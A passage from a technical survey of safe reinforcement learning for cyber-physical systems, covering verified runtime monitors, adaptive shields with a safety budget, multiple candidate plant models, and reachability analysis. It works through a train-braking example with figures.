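Applying the method to Ctrl alone gives a controller monitor, and applying it to Ctrl and Plant together gives a model monitor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) shows both for a car that can either accelerate at rate A or coast. The controller monitor checks that the chosen acceleration is A or 0 and that the software has not changed the recorded position and speed. The model monitor also checks the physics, so after t seconds of acceleration from speed v, the speed must have risen by At and the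 position by vt + At²/2.

No real speedometer would match those equations exactly, so a usable plant model has to allow a range of outcomes, as the bounds on gain and bias do for the train. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* extends the approach to plants whose state the sensors only partly measure. A ModelPlex monitor can raise false alarms if the reduction to arithmetic used stricter steps than necessary, but the safety guarantee holds whenever the monitor returns true.

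Switching from an untrusted controller to a trusted one is an older idea called the Simplex architecture. Unlike Simplex monitors, ModelPlex monitors come from the verified model, carry their own correctness proof and check the plant as well as the controls, according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019). The monitor still has to run as machine code, which could contain its own errors. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three theorem provers to extend the guarantee to the executable program, and evaluated the resulting controller and monitors on commodity robot hardware.

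### Restricting a learner to proved actions

Fulton and Platzer used the two monitors to restrict a reinforcement learner, a method they call justified speculative control. At each step, the model monitor compares the last change of state with the model. If they agree, the controller monitor removes every action that the proof does not cover, and the learner chooses among the rest. They proved that, in an environment the model describes accurately, every state the learner reaches during and after training is safe. The result holds for any reinforcement learning algorithm because the proof does not depend on how the learner chooses.

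If the model monitor's check fails, the method lets the learner take any action rather than stopping the machine. Fulton and Platzer reason that the list of safe actions came from a model that has just proved wrong, so enforcing it is no longer justified. The theorem gives no protection in this situation.

They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car and can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. The learner used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. After 100,000 training steps, they ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states where a crash was avoidable. The unrestricted learner's policy crashed from 10,492 of them, while the restricted learner's never crashed.

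The restricted policy still drove poorly. It lost track of the car ahead in runs from 12,375 starting states and kept a steady distance in runs from only 473, compared with 72 for the unrestricted policy. Fulton and Platzer write that the restriction led to fewer cases of falling behind, but their table shows more than five times as many as without it. Falling behind is always safe in their model, so the monitors did not prevent it, and the learner had evidently not yet found a much better way to drive.

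A second experiment deliberately violated the model by adding a fault that, with 5% probability, moved the cars two units closer together. Policies trained with the restriction then crashed from three to seven starting states. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the learner for returning to states that fit the model. With this reward, the number of starting states that led to a crash fell from 41 to 34 when the fault probability was 50%, and from 18 to 16 when it was 25%. Differences this small could be due to chance. A follow-up, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), replaces the single model with several.

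A single fixed model has another drawback: the monitors go on enforcing any caution that the engineers built into it, whatever the measurements show.

### One proof for a family of plants

Feng and colleagues' framework removes this drawback by splitting the quantities in the model into three kinds. Constants, such as the cycle length T, have values that are available to the software. Unknowns, such as the gain and the bias, have fixed true values that are not available to it. Bounds are the current limits on the unknowns. The plant program may use the unknowns, because the real train responds according to its true gain, but the controller program has to run on the train, so it may use only the constants, the bounds and the measured state.

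For the train, let g_lo and g_hi be the lower and upper bounds on the gain, and let c_hi be the upper bound on the bias. The largest braking command is B. Full braking then slows the train by at least g_lo B − c_hi, and the invariant is that this rate is positive and that

x + v²/(2(g_lo B − c_hi)) ≤ e.

A designer writes all this in a specification language. A compiler turns the specification into a shield and a list of proof obligations, which are dL formulas that someone has to prove before the shield can be trusted:

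1. The invariant implies the safety property.
2. If the invariant and the bounds are true, they remain sufficient for the invariant to hold after one pass through the controller and the plant.
3. In every state where the invariant and the bounds are true, the controller permits at least one action.
4. Tightening a bound never makes the invariant false.
5. Each rule for calculating a new bound is sound.

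The third obligation guarantees that a fallback action always exists. For the train, this action is full braking. The designer has to identify such an action to complete the proof, so obtaining the fallback controller takes little extra work.

The fourth is not part of an ordinary invariant proof. It is needed here because the numbers inside the invariant change while the train is moving. Suppose a designer calculated the stopping distance from the midpoint of the gain's range. With a range of 0.5 to 1.2 and no bias, the midpoint is 0.85 and the stopping distance at 20 m/s is 235 m. If new data then lowered the upper bound to 0.9, the midpoint would fall to 0.7 and the distance would rise to 286 m. A train 250 m from the limit would go from a permitted state to a forbidden one even though its position and speed had not changed, and no action could undo that.

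The actual invariant avoids this problem because new data can only raise g_lo and lower c_hi, so the guaranteed braking rate never falls and the required distance never grows. If the invariant held before an update, it still holds afterward, and any action the shield accepted in a given state remains acceptable in that state.

### The train's test in numbers

Suppose the learner proposes a command u ≥ 0. The highest acceleration this could produce is a_hi = g_hi u + c_hi. The controller monitor assumes that rate for the whole cycle and then the weakest possible brakes:

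x + vT + a_hi T²/2 + (v + a_hi T)²/(2(g_lo B − c_hi)) ≤ e.

Suppose the train is moving at 20 m/s, with T = 1 second and B = 1, and the learner proposes its strongest acceleration, u = 0.5. Under the initial bounds, the gain is between 0.5 and 1.2 and the bias is at most 0.1, so the actual acceleration could be as high as 0.7 m/s². At that rate, the train would cover 20.35 m in one second and reach 20.7 m/s. Stopping from there at the guaranteed deceleration of 0.4 m/s² takes 535.6 m, so the shield allows the command only if the limit is at least 556 m away.

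| What the software can rely on | Highest acceleration (m/s²) | Guaranteed braking (m/s²) | Distance required for u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 0.5 to 1.2, bias at most 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 556 m |
| Gain 0.75 to 0.85, bias at most 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.70 | 320 m |
| True values: gain 0.8, bias 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 280 m |

Narrower bounds help by lowering the speed the train might reach and raising the braking it is guaranteed to have. Most of the benefit comes from the braking. Once measurements have narrowed the gain to within 0.05 of its true value, the shield requires only 40 m more than it would if the gain were known exactly.

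The test needs a change for braking commands. Feng and colleagues print it with g_hi for every command, but when u is negative, a higher gain means stronger braking, so the worst case is g_lo. With u = −0.4 and the initial bounds, the printed test requires 501 m, while the worst case requires 515 m. If the limit were 505 m away, the shield would accept the command. One second later, a train with a gain of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 would be 485 m from the limit but would need 495 m to stop. The second proof obligation is meant to catch this kind of mistake, since it can't be proved for the printed test. Feng and colleagues report proofs for their four case studies, none of which uses this version of the train.

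### Rules for tightening the bounds

The software may calculate a new bound in three ways. It can take one directly from the assumptions, such as a known maximum slope, or adapt a bound it established earlier. Neither of these introduces a new chance of error. The third way, called aggregation, averages noisy readings and adds a margin.

For the train's gain, aggregation uses pairs of readings at different commands. If the commands were u_i and u_j, with u_j larger, then

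gain = (ω_j − ω_i)/(u_j − u_i) + (η_j − η_i)/(u_j − u_i),

where ω is a reading and η is its unknown noise. The first fraction is observable and the second is not. The designer has to prove only this kind of relation, in which no probabilities appear. The framework then averages the observable parts over many readings and works out how large the averaged noise could be, except with a chosen probability ε. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, an average of n readings with equal weights needs a margin of z σ/√n, where z is about 5.2 for ε = 10⁻⁷.

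The train needs roughly 300 readings, or five minutes at one per second, before it can use the 320 m distance. With noise of 0.1 m/s² and commands that alternate between −1 and 0.5, it takes just under 100 pairs of readings to get a margin of 0.05 on the gain. A margin of 0.05 on the bias takes about 110 readings while coasting. The two bounds on the gain and the one on the bias each use 10⁻⁷ of the allowed probability of error.

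If the noise is not normally distributed, the framework uses general inequalities instead, and the size of the margin depends heavily on which one is chosen. Suppose the noise is spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s² and the software averages 20 readings at ε = 10⁻⁶. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the limits on the noise, gives a margin of about 0.35 m/s². Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only its variance, gives about 39 m/s², which is too large to be useful for a train.

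### The safety budget

All these error probabilities come out of the fixed total for the whole run, which Feng and colleagues call the safety budget. The software deducts the error probability of each aggregation attempt beforehand, whether or not the new bound proves tighter than the old one. Because the budget then accounts for the possibility that either bound is wrong, the software can keep the tighter one. It skips any attempt whose error probability exceeds what remains in the budget.

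An inference policy decides when to aggregate, which readings to include, how to weight them and how much of the budget to use. It can be a fixed rule, or it can be trained by reinforcement learning along with the control policy. A poor inference policy wastes the budget, but two restrictions prevent it from making the shield unsafe.

The first is that the inference policy may depend on which readings exist and the states in which the machine took them, but not on their values. Suppose the software calculated a separate bound from each of 1,000 readings, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, and kept only the most favourable. That bound would have a 63% chance of being false. Feng and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers run many statistical tests and report the one that worked.

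The second restriction is that the software may use a reading in only one cycle, although several bounds may share it within that cycle. This is necessary because a reading affects the machine's behaviour, which can reveal whether the reading was favourable. For example, a favourable reading tightens a bound, which lets the train accelerate. A policy that receives the train's speed as an input could then select that reading again without access to its value. Confidence sets that hold at all times simultaneously, such as the one by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, do not need this restriction and can keep using every reading.

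### An unknown that varies along the track

Gain and bias are single numbers, but the slope of a railway line varies from place to place. For such unknowns, the framework uses local bounds, which hold only for the machine's current state. Let f(x) be the acceleration that the slope causes at position x. The designer assumes that f is never greater than F and that it changes by at most k per metre. The software can then take an upper bound on f at one place and add kd to get a bound that holds d metres away.

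In one of the case studies, the train brakes at 4 m/s², F is 3 m/s² and k is 0.0025 per second squared. A shield that uses only F can guarantee just 1 m/s² of deceleration, so a train travelling at 30 m/s may need 450 m to stop. If measurements have established that the slope does not speed up the train at its current position, then f(x) ≤ 0 there. Over the next 450 m, f can rise to at most 1.125 m/s², so the train decelerates at 2.875 m/s² or more and stops within 157 m.

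The bound must remain valid as the train moves and the slope changes. The shield's model therefore includes a variable y that starts at the current local bound and grows at the rate kv. When the train moves at speed v, f(x) changes at a rate of at most kv, so it cannot exceed y. dL has a proof rule for comparing rates of change in this way, which lets it prove the bound without solving the equations of motion and handle differential equations that have no convenient solution.

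### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem of Feng and colleagues applies when the assumptions, the initial bounds and the invariant are all true at the start, and the environment is compatible with the specification. The safety property then holds at every step of the run with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the safety budget.

The proof is by induction on the machine's cycles. If the bounds are true and the invariant holds, the third obligation ensures that an action is available, and the second ensures that the invariant still holds after it. The induction can fail only if a newly calculated bound is false. The probability of this is at most the amount deducted from the budget, and the total deducted never exceeds ε.

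Only tightening the bounds therefore adds to the probability of failure, so the train's shield can keep checking actions for years without increasing it. When the budget is used up, the bounds stop improving, but the guarantee continues to hold indefinitely.

The proof applies only if the real plant is compatible with the model. Every change in the plant's state must be one that the plant program allows for some fixed values of the unknowns, and the measurement noise must be independent and have the declared distribution. If the model has a constant gain, a train whose brakes fade or fail during the run is not compatible with it, and detecting such a change requires separate methods. The compiled shield consists of the rules for updating bounds, the controller monitor and the fallback. It does not check whether the plant is compatible unless the engineers add a model monitor.

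### Four case studies in simulation

Feng and colleagues tested the framework on four simulated tasks. In each, they compared a learner with an adaptive shield, one without a shield, and one with a shield whose bounds never tighten, which is similar to Fulton and Platzer's method. To make the comparison fair, they gave all three learners the same running estimates of the unknowns as inputs. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

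In *Sisyphean Train*, a train must repeatedly climb the same hill and stop within the last 100 m before a station. It starts 1,000 m away at 30 m/s, and every second the controller chooses between accelerating and braking at 4 m/s². The controller earns 10 points for stopping in the right place and loses 10 for overshooting and 0.05 for each step. The budget for the whole training is 10⁻³.

In *Versatile Train*, the track changes every episode, so the train has to gather new information each time. The budget is 10⁻⁷ per episode. One version has quickly changing slopes and accurate sensors, and the other has nearly constant slopes and noisy sensors.

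In *Crossing the River*, a robot has to find a bridge two metres wide at night. The robot's motion is fully known but the location of the safe crossing is not, so the unknown is part of the safety property rather than the plant. The robot's lamp reveals the bridge only within five metres, and the robot loses extra points while the lamp is on.

*Revisiting ACAS X* is named after a collision avoidance system for aircraft. An aircraft has 40 seconds to avoid an approaching intruder, which may or may not follow the same avoidance rules. The paper gives the required vertical separation as 500 m in one passage and 200 m in another. Two independent pieces of evidence each have a 10⁻⁴ probability of wrongly indicating that a rule-breaking intruder is compliant. Relying on one alone would exceed the episode's budget of 10⁻⁷, but the probability that both are wrong is 10⁻⁸, so the shield may rely on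 them together and permit a gentler manoeuvre.

| Task | Return without shield | Crashes without shield (training / testing) | Return with fixed shield | Return with adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisyphean Train | 8.3 | 110.7 / 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Versatile Train, changing slopes | 10.0 | 102.7 / 0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Versatile Train, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 94.3 / 0.7 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Crossing the River | 3.9 | 325.7 / 0.7 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
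| Revisiting ACAS X | 6.7 | 987.0 / 25.0 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

The figures are averages over the three seeds, and there were no crashes with either kind of shield. The adaptive shield recovered most of the performance lost with the fixed shield, and on the last two tasks it performed as well as no shield, within the variation between seeds. With the fixed shield, the robot never crossed the river, and its return of −5.0 is exactly the penalty for waiting 50 steps.

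In the river task, the adaptive learner discovered how to look for information. It walked to the river, switched on the lamp and followed the bank until it saw the bridge. With its learned inference policies, the train sensibly combined a few readings at a time on quickly changing slopes and waited for larger batches when its sensors were noisy. A fixed rule that aggregated at every step scored 9.6 in the first setting and 6.4 in the second, one that aggregated every 20 steps scored 8.5 and 8.7, and the learned policy scored 9.1 in both. Feng and colleagues describe the learned policy as matching the best fixed rule, which is slightly generous for the first setting. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Chebyshev's on the Sisyphean Train reduced the return from 7.0 to 5.4, about the same as with no updates to the bounds.

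The absence of crashes can't confirm the failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per episode, which rests on the proof. Three runs of 400,000 steps contain at most 1.2 million episodes, so at that rate the expected number of failures is at most 0.12. The simulated plants also satisfied the shields' assumptions, so the experiments did not test what happens when a model is wrong.

Runs with larger budgets are more informative because failures are frequent enough to count. On the Versatile Train with noisy sensors, training averaged 124 crashes with a budget of 0.1 per episode, 0.3 crashes with a budget of 10⁻³, and none with budgets of 10⁻⁵ or less. Lowering the budget reduced the return most in the aircraft task, from 10.1 at a budget of 0.1 to 6.0 at 10⁻⁹.

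### What replaced actions do to learning

When a shield replaces an action, the designer must choose whether the learner trains on the proposed action or the replacement. Feng and colleagues used soft actor-critic, which stores past steps in a buffer and trains on them repeatedly. Their buffer pairs the action the learner proposed with the state and reward that followed the fallback action. If the learner proposes accelerating near the limit and the shield brakes instead, the buffer records that accelerating slowed the train down.

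This is true for the train and shield combined, which is the environment the learner has to control, but not for the train alone. The data stay consistent even as the shield becomes more permissive, because the learner's inputs include the current bounds and the remaining budget. It can therefore learn that the same command has different effects under different bounds.

The drawback is that training does little to discourage unsafe proposals. The only penalty for a blocked proposal is any reward lost by taking the fallback action instead, so the policy may come to rely on the shield to brake at the right moment, and could be dangerous without it. In Fulton and Platzer's scheme, the learner picks from a list of only safe actions, so it always learns from the action it took, but it learns nothing about the actions the monitor removed.

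Overrides also reduce excitation. While the shield keeps applying full braking, every new reading is taken at u = −1, so the bounds on the gain cannot improve.

### The work that remains for people

The shield takes little computation to run because the hard reasoning happens before deployment. In the four case studies, it took between 0.4 and 2.4 milliseconds per step in unoptimised Python, and never more than 15% of the training time. Most of that time went into updating the bounds; checking an action only requires evaluating a single formula.

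The designer has to prepare the proofs. The case studies produced 32 proof obligations, with the two train tasks sharing one set. KeYmaera X proved 27 automatically or with a trivial hint, and Feng and colleagues estimate an experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour. The hardest was the invariant for the train on varying slopes. Its proof treats braking and accelerating separately and takes four steps for each. Rechecking all the finished proofs takes about two minutes on a laptop.

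How much of the proof can be automated depends on the model. If the unknowns are single numbers and the equations of motion have polynomial solutions, as for the train with constant gain and bias, an algorithm can in principle decide every proof obligation. Models with unknown functions, such as a slope profile, may need manual proofs. The proof times exclude the work of writing the model, choosing which quantities to treat as unknown, and finding an invariant. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that specifying such models takes considerable skill.

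## Keeping several candidate models and discarding refuted ones

A proof with symbolic bounds covers plants that obey the same equations but differ in their parameter values. When the equations themselves are in doubt, engineers can prepare several complete models before deployment, each with its own proof, and use data from the running machine to rule out the wrong ones. For example, the models might describe a nearby obstacle as standing still, moving in a straight line or swinging from side to side. Fulton and Platzer first presented this idea, under the name model update learning, in *Safe AI for CPS* (2018). CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines controlled by software. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave the full algorithm and its safety proof.

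### The algorithm

Each candidate model comes with a safety proof, a controller monitor and a model monitor, which ModelPlex extracts from the proved model. The set of candidates is finite. In plain pseudocode, the method is:

```
candidates = all models in the starting set
repeat every control cycle:
    measure the current state
    if this is not the first cycle:
        remove every candidate whose model monitor rejects
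            (previous state, last action, current state)
    permitted = actions that pass the controller monitor
                of every remaining candidate
    action = the learner's choice from permitted
    apply the action, then observe the new state and the reward
    update the learner
```

As with justified speculative control, any reinforcement learning algorithm can serve as the learner.

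Suppose the train from the earlier sections has three candidate models and, for now, perfect sensors. Full braking slows it at 0.8 m/s² on a dry rail, 0.5 m/s² on a wet rail and 0.3 m/s² on a contaminated rail, so from 20 m/s it needs 250, 400 or 667 m to stop. Coasting for another second covers 20 m, so all three controller monitors permit it only if the limit is at least 687 m away, which is the distance required by the most pessimistic candidate, the contaminated rail.

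At 680 m, coasting is no longer on the list and the train brakes fully for one second. If its speed falls to 19.2 m/s, the rail is dry, because the other two candidate models predicted 19.5 and 19.7 m/s. The software then removes them, and the train now needs only 230 m to stop. It has about 660 m left, so the learner can release the brakes.

### Where the candidates come from

Writing and proving each candidate model by hand would take a lot of work. A verification-preserving model update reduces this work by changing a model and its proof together. It takes a dL formula and the script that proves it, and returns a new formula with a script that proves it. The equations of motion are assumptions about the world, and the controller's tests follow from those equations and the safety property, so an update can often change the equations and derive the tests again.

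| Update | Change to the model | Change to the controller or proof |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter instantiation | A measured number replaces a symbol, such as the braking rate | The same number replaces the symbol in the proof |
| Automatic parameter instantiation | The software finds out which symbols are parameters | The starting conditions restrict the values they can take |
| Approximate bounds | A series expansion replaces a worst-case limit | Extra proof steps show that the approximation is still a valid bound |
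| Disturbance term | A bounded error enters the equations | The controller's tests leave room for the error |
| Moving obstacle | A fixed point starts to move, for example in a circle | The controller keeps clear of the whole circle |
| Learning linear dynamics | Data from earlier runs supply the equations, without a starting model | The software derives a controller and a proof |

For instance, a disturbance of up to 0.1 m/s² reduces the dry-rail model's guaranteed braking rate from 0.8 to 0.7 m/s². The updated controller then requires a braking distance of 286 m instead of 250 m.

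A proof protects against mistakes in the controller but not against mistakes in the model of its environment. For example, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* gives the equations x′ = −y and y′ = −x for an obstacle moving in a circle. These describe a hyperbola; for a circle, one of the minus signs should be a plus.

Fulton and Platzer recommend applying the updates at design time because recomputing models and proofs is slow. Learning linear dynamics, for example, involves an exhaustive search through possible equations. Engineers can also apply every update to every model, then to the results, and so on up to a fixed depth. The true model then need not be one they wrote by hand, as long as some sequence of updates leads to it. But the number of candidates grows quickly. If each of five updates produces one new model from every model it is applied to, a single starting model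 becomes up to 156 models after three rounds.

### Why the true model has to be in the set

The safety theorem assumes that one of the candidate models describes the plant accurately. Its proof shows by induction on control cycles that the plant has been safe so far and that the accurate model is still among the candidates.

Both claims hold at the start by assumption. In each later cycle, the learner's action has passed the controller monitor of every remaining candidate, including the true one. The plant responds as the true model allows, so the true model's offline proof covers the new state, which is therefore safe. The true model's monitor also accepts the observed change, so the software keeps that model for the next cycle.

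As printed, the induction carries forward only that the current state is safe. That is too weak, because a train can be short of the limit but already unable to stop in time. The argument works if the induction carries forward the whole run, because the dL proof covers every run of the true model from a permitted start. Nobody knows at the start which candidate is true, so the machine has to begin in a state that every candidate permits.

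The true model must be among the candidates when the learner acts. If the rail is so icy that full braking achieves only 0.1 m/s², the train needs 2,000 m to stop. All three candidates still allow it to coast at 700 m, so their agreement does not show that coasting is safe.

The induction also requires each model's monitor to accept every change of state the model allows, so that the true model stays in the set. The definition of a model monitor guarantees only the converse, that the model allows every change the monitor accepts. A ModelPlex monitor that can raise false alarms therefore does not meet the requirement. With a single model, a false alarm can cause a needless intervention, but here a false alarm from the true model's monitor permanently removes that model.

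The safety proof does not depend on removing wrong candidates. The method requires only that models which fit the data stay in the set, so software that kept refuted models for a while would be just as safe, although more cautious.

### When no action is safe for every candidate

The method also assumes that in every state at least one action passes all the remaining controller monitors. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* lists this as a condition and does not derive it from the safety of the individual models.

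The condition holds for the train because full braking is the safest action on any rail. It can fail when the candidates require opposite actions. Suppose an aircraft meets an intruder that will either climb or descend, and the two are already too close for level flight to be safe. The aircraft should descend if the intruder climbs, and climb if it descends. Each model has a correct proof and a safe action, but no action is safe under both, so the algorithm has no action it can allow the learner to take.

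Engineers would therefore have to prove that there is always an action safe under every candidate model. The framework of Feng and colleagues requires a proof of the corresponding claim. In the aircraft example, such a proof would fail unless the controller acted earlier, while some action was still safe under both possibilities.

### Experiments that tell the candidates apart

A controller can run safely for a long time without identifying which candidate model is true. All three train models predict constant speed while the train coasts, so coasting refutes none of them. Every action must then be safe under every remaining model, a constraint that Fulton and Platzer call "often restrictive".

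Active experimentation makes the learner prefer safe actions that refute at least one candidate. Each model needs an additional function that predicts the next state for a given action and duration. The software uses these functions to look for an action for which the remaining candidates predict different next states. A setting called the elimination rate determines how often the learner must choose such an experiment instead of the action it would otherwise take.

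Suppose every state has, for each wrong candidate, an action that is safe under all the models and would refute that candidate. Then the set eventually shrinks to the true model with probability 1. If the learner refutes a wrong candidate in at least 10% of cycles, removing nine of them takes at most 90 cycles on average. The condition is demanding because it applies to every state. Even the train does not meet it, since it cannot test its brakes while standing at a platform.

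Without that condition, the learner can make progress at every opportunity and still end up with more than one model. Fulton and Platzer give a counterexample in which a controller can set a quantity x to 0 at any time, but to 1 only at the start. Afterwards x changes at a rate F, and the three candidate models are F = 0, F = 5 and F = x.

Suppose the candidates are F = 0, F = 5 and F = x, the truth is F = 0, and the learner begins by setting x to 0. x stays at 0, which refutes F = 5, so the experiment counts as a success. But F = x also predicts that x stays at 0, so it survives, and the learner can no longer set x to 1. Starting at 1 would have refuted both wrong candidates, because both predict growth and x would have stayed at 1, but a learner that looks only one step ahead has no reason to prefer that action.

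Safety constraints can also prevent an experiment. If a bridge is too weak to carry the train under one candidate model, only crossing the bridge would refute that model, but the model's controller monitor prevents the crossing. The train then avoids the bridge indefinitely, even if the bridge is sound.

Experiments reduce reward because they replace the action the learner expected to be best. If the train brakes fully for one second at 20 m/s on a dry rail and then accelerates at 0.4 m/s² back to its old speed, it loses about 1.2 m, or 0.06 seconds, plus some energy and comfort. This loss is small, but the experiment may have no benefit, because the monitors will make the train brake at 687 m anyway and that braking provides the same information.

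Experiments are worth more when the default safe action reveals nothing. In the river task of Feng and colleagues, the robot could wait safely forever without finding the bridge. An experiment's value also depends on which candidate it removes. If it rules out the wet rail but not the contaminated one, the train still has to keep 667 m free. The elimination rate does not account for this, so the learner may run experiments that do not widen its choice of actions.

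### The cruise control experiment

Fulton and Platzer tested model update learning on a simulated car that follows another car. The controller sets the relative acceleration, but the car achieves only p times the commanded value. The factor p is unknown and changes at random between episodes, but stays constant within each one. They used the disturbance and parameter updates to add p to the model, derive a proved controller and pick the right value of p during operation.

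Training lasted 1,000 episodes of up to 100 steps. Model update learning had no crashes and earned substantially more reward than the same researchers' 2018 method, which lifts all restrictions once its single model fails and had 204 crashes. The comparison favours the newer method because its candidates included the true value of p. It therefore shows the benefit of having the right model available, but not how the method would do with a slightly wrong set of candidates. It also doesn't measure how much experimenting hurts performance, because it doesn't include a version of the method that never experiments.

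The software in the experiment was not fully verified. The simulation replaced continuous motion with a conservative discrete approximation, and Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors by hand from ModelPlex's C output into Python. The proof does not cover mistakes in either step. They note that the VeriPhy toolchain could remove this gap, but they did not use it.

In a second simulation, a car first crossed an intersection with another car in it and then had to avoid a pedestrian who might step onto a crosswalk. Each candidate model belonged to one part of the task. When the car finished a part, the software restored the full set of candidates. This is safe if every state in which one part can end is a permitted starting state for every part that can follow it.

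Restoring the set of candidate models also matters when the plant changes. The basic algorithm never brings back a refuted model, yet a train may meet wet leaves on the tenth kilometre after the contaminated-rail model was ruled out on the first. Engineers can schedule a reset at known boundaries, such as the entrance to a forest, but they cannot schedule one for an unexpected change.

### What one noisy reading can do

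The theory assumes that the plant's state and the action exactly determine its response, and a single mismatch removes a model. With real sensors, this rule can remove every candidate at once. If the train brakes fully on a dry rail and the accelerometer reads −0.75 m/s² instead of −0.80, the algorithm discards all three candidates. As written, it then permits every action, because no monitors remain to reject one.

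A tolerance helps, but choosing its size is hard. Suppose the accelerometer noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², and a model monitor accepts readings within 0.3 m/s² of its prediction. The true model then fails about once in 370 readings. At one reading per second, the software has a 50% chance of discarding it within about four and a half minutes.

Discarding the true model can be dangerous. Suppose the rail is contaminated and the train briefly tests its brakes early in the journey. A single reading of 0.65 m/s² would remove the contaminated-rail candidate and keep the other two. If the train then coasted, the controller monitors would let it continue until about 400 m before the limit, where the wet-rail model requires full braking. Braking from there, the train would pass the limit at almost 13 m/s.

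A much wider tolerance makes discarding the true model unlikely but slows learning. Keeping the probability of discarding it during a day's 86,400 readings below one in a million requires a tolerance of about 0.68 m/s². On a dry rail, only a reading above 1.18 m/s² would then refute the wet-rail model. This happens about once in 14,000 readings at full braking, or once in several hundred stops.

The software does better if it combines readings. It can compute how probable all the data so far are under each candidate, and remove a candidate only when the data are a million times more probable under another one. For the dry and wet rails, this usually takes about four readings at full braking. The chance that a comparison with a given rival ever removes the true model is at most one in a million, however long the run lasts. This follows from the same gambler's-fortune argument that Abbasi-Yadkori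 and colleagues used for confidence sets. The safety theorem never requires a removal, so the software can wait for more evidence, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic and depends on an accurate description of the noise.

If the noise is bounded, each model can include the bound, and the data will then never refute the true model. This holds only if the bound is correct, as in set-membership identification. In *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) states that the safety guarantees hold only if sensor errors stay within bounds, and considers justifying those bounds the real remaining challenge.

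Later methods avoid the single-mismatch rule by replacing the list of models with a continuous set. In the framework of Feng and colleagues, a stray reading shifts an average slightly, and the safety budget covers the small chance that the resulting bound is false. A continuous set also avoids the long lists needed when continuous parameters are divided into steps. With 20 steps for each of six unknowns, a list would contain 64 million models. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that engineers could in principle prepare a separate set of permitted actions for every possible model, but their single proof makes this unnecessary. However, the proof covers only plants that fit one set of equations with unknown terms.

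*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar step for Markov decision processes, models in which each action leads to several possible next states with fixed probabilities. A single unlikely outcome cannot refute such a model, so the evidence has to come from the frequencies of outcomes over many steps. For the parts of the model that affect safety, the method uses data to learn a set of possible probabilities, with a stated confidence that the set contains the true ones. It then builds a shield that, under mild assumptions, permits exactly those policies that are safe for every model in the set. According to the paper, most earlier shields on learned dynamics had no guarantee for a finite amount of data. The method handles random plant responses, but a Markov decision process assumes the current state is known, so measurement errors need separate treatment.

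## Predicting ahead with the learned model

Symbolic proofs and lists of candidate models both rely on safety arguments that engineers finish before deployment. When engineers can't write down the plant's equations in advance, the software has to check each action while the machine runs. It predicts every state the plant could reach over the next few control cycles and permits the action only if all of them are acceptable.

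### Two cycles of the train

The reachable set after N steps contains every state the plant could be in at that step, given its possible starting states, inputs and disturbances. The exact set is usually too hard to compute, so the software computes an over-approximation, which is a larger set that is certain to contain the exact one. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, the plant is safe at that step. If it contains one, the result is inconclusive, because the plant may never reach that state.

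Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to compute such a set. It replaces each uncertain number with a range and works out the smallest and largest result of every operation. Suppose the train is at position 0 with a speed of 20 m/s, and the learner proposes its strongest acceleration, u = 0.5, for one second. The software predicts the train's motion during this second and then during one second of full braking. With acceleration a, the speed changes by a each second, and the distance travelled in that second equals the speed at its start plus a/2.

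| | Gain 0.5 to 1.2, bias within ±0.1 | Gain 0.75 to 0.85, bias within ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration in the first second (m/s²) | 0.15 to 0.70 | 0.325 to 0.475 |
| Speed after one second (m/s) | 20.15 to 20.70 | 20.325 to 20.475 |
| Acceleration in the second second (m/s²) | −1.30 to −0.40 | −0.90 to −0.70 |
| Speed after two seconds (m/s) | 18.85 to 20.30 | 19.425 to 19.775 |
| Position after two seconds (m) | 39.57 to 40.85 | 40.03 to 40.37 |

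The range of positions is about four times as wide with the wider parameter bounds as with the narrower ones, and the difference grows with time. After ten seconds of full braking from 20 m/s, the train could be anywhere between 135 and 180 m under the wider bounds, and between 155 and 165 m under the narrower ones.

Part of this width is due to the method. The upper limit of 40.85 m comes from using a gain of 1.2 while the train accelerates and 0.5 while it brakes, although the gain is constant. Keeping the same gain and bias in both seconds gives positions from 39.93 to 40.50 m, a range less than half as wide.

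### What the last predicted state must guarantee

Suppose the limit is 100 m ahead. The train travels less than 41 m in the two-second prediction, so the acceleration passes a check of the safety property alone, even though the train needs at least 250 m to stop.

A short prediction is therefore enough only if it ends in a state from which the fallback controller is known to work. For the train, the invariant identifies these states. In the worst case, the train is at 40.85 m after two seconds, moving at 20.30 m/s, and needs another 515 m to stop at the guaranteed braking rate of 0.4 m/s². The limit must then be at least 556 m away, the same distance that the previously proved formula requires. Predicting a second cycle makes no difference here because the invariant already accounts for all later braking.

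A longer prediction helps when engineers have proved the fallback only for a small set of states. If they have shown that it works below 5 m/s, for instance, the prediction has to cover the time full braking may take to reach that speed, about 40 seconds. If the learner's next proposal fails its check, the machine can carry out the fallback covered by the previous successful check, so repeated finite predictions can protect a run of any length.

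### Sets of models computed from noisy data

*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2021) computes reachable sets without first choosing a single model. In the basic version, the plant is linear, so the next state is Ax + Bu + w, where A and B are unknown matrices and w is a disturbance within known limits. The method finds a set of matrices that includes every pair (A, B) that could have produced the data, then predicts with the whole set.

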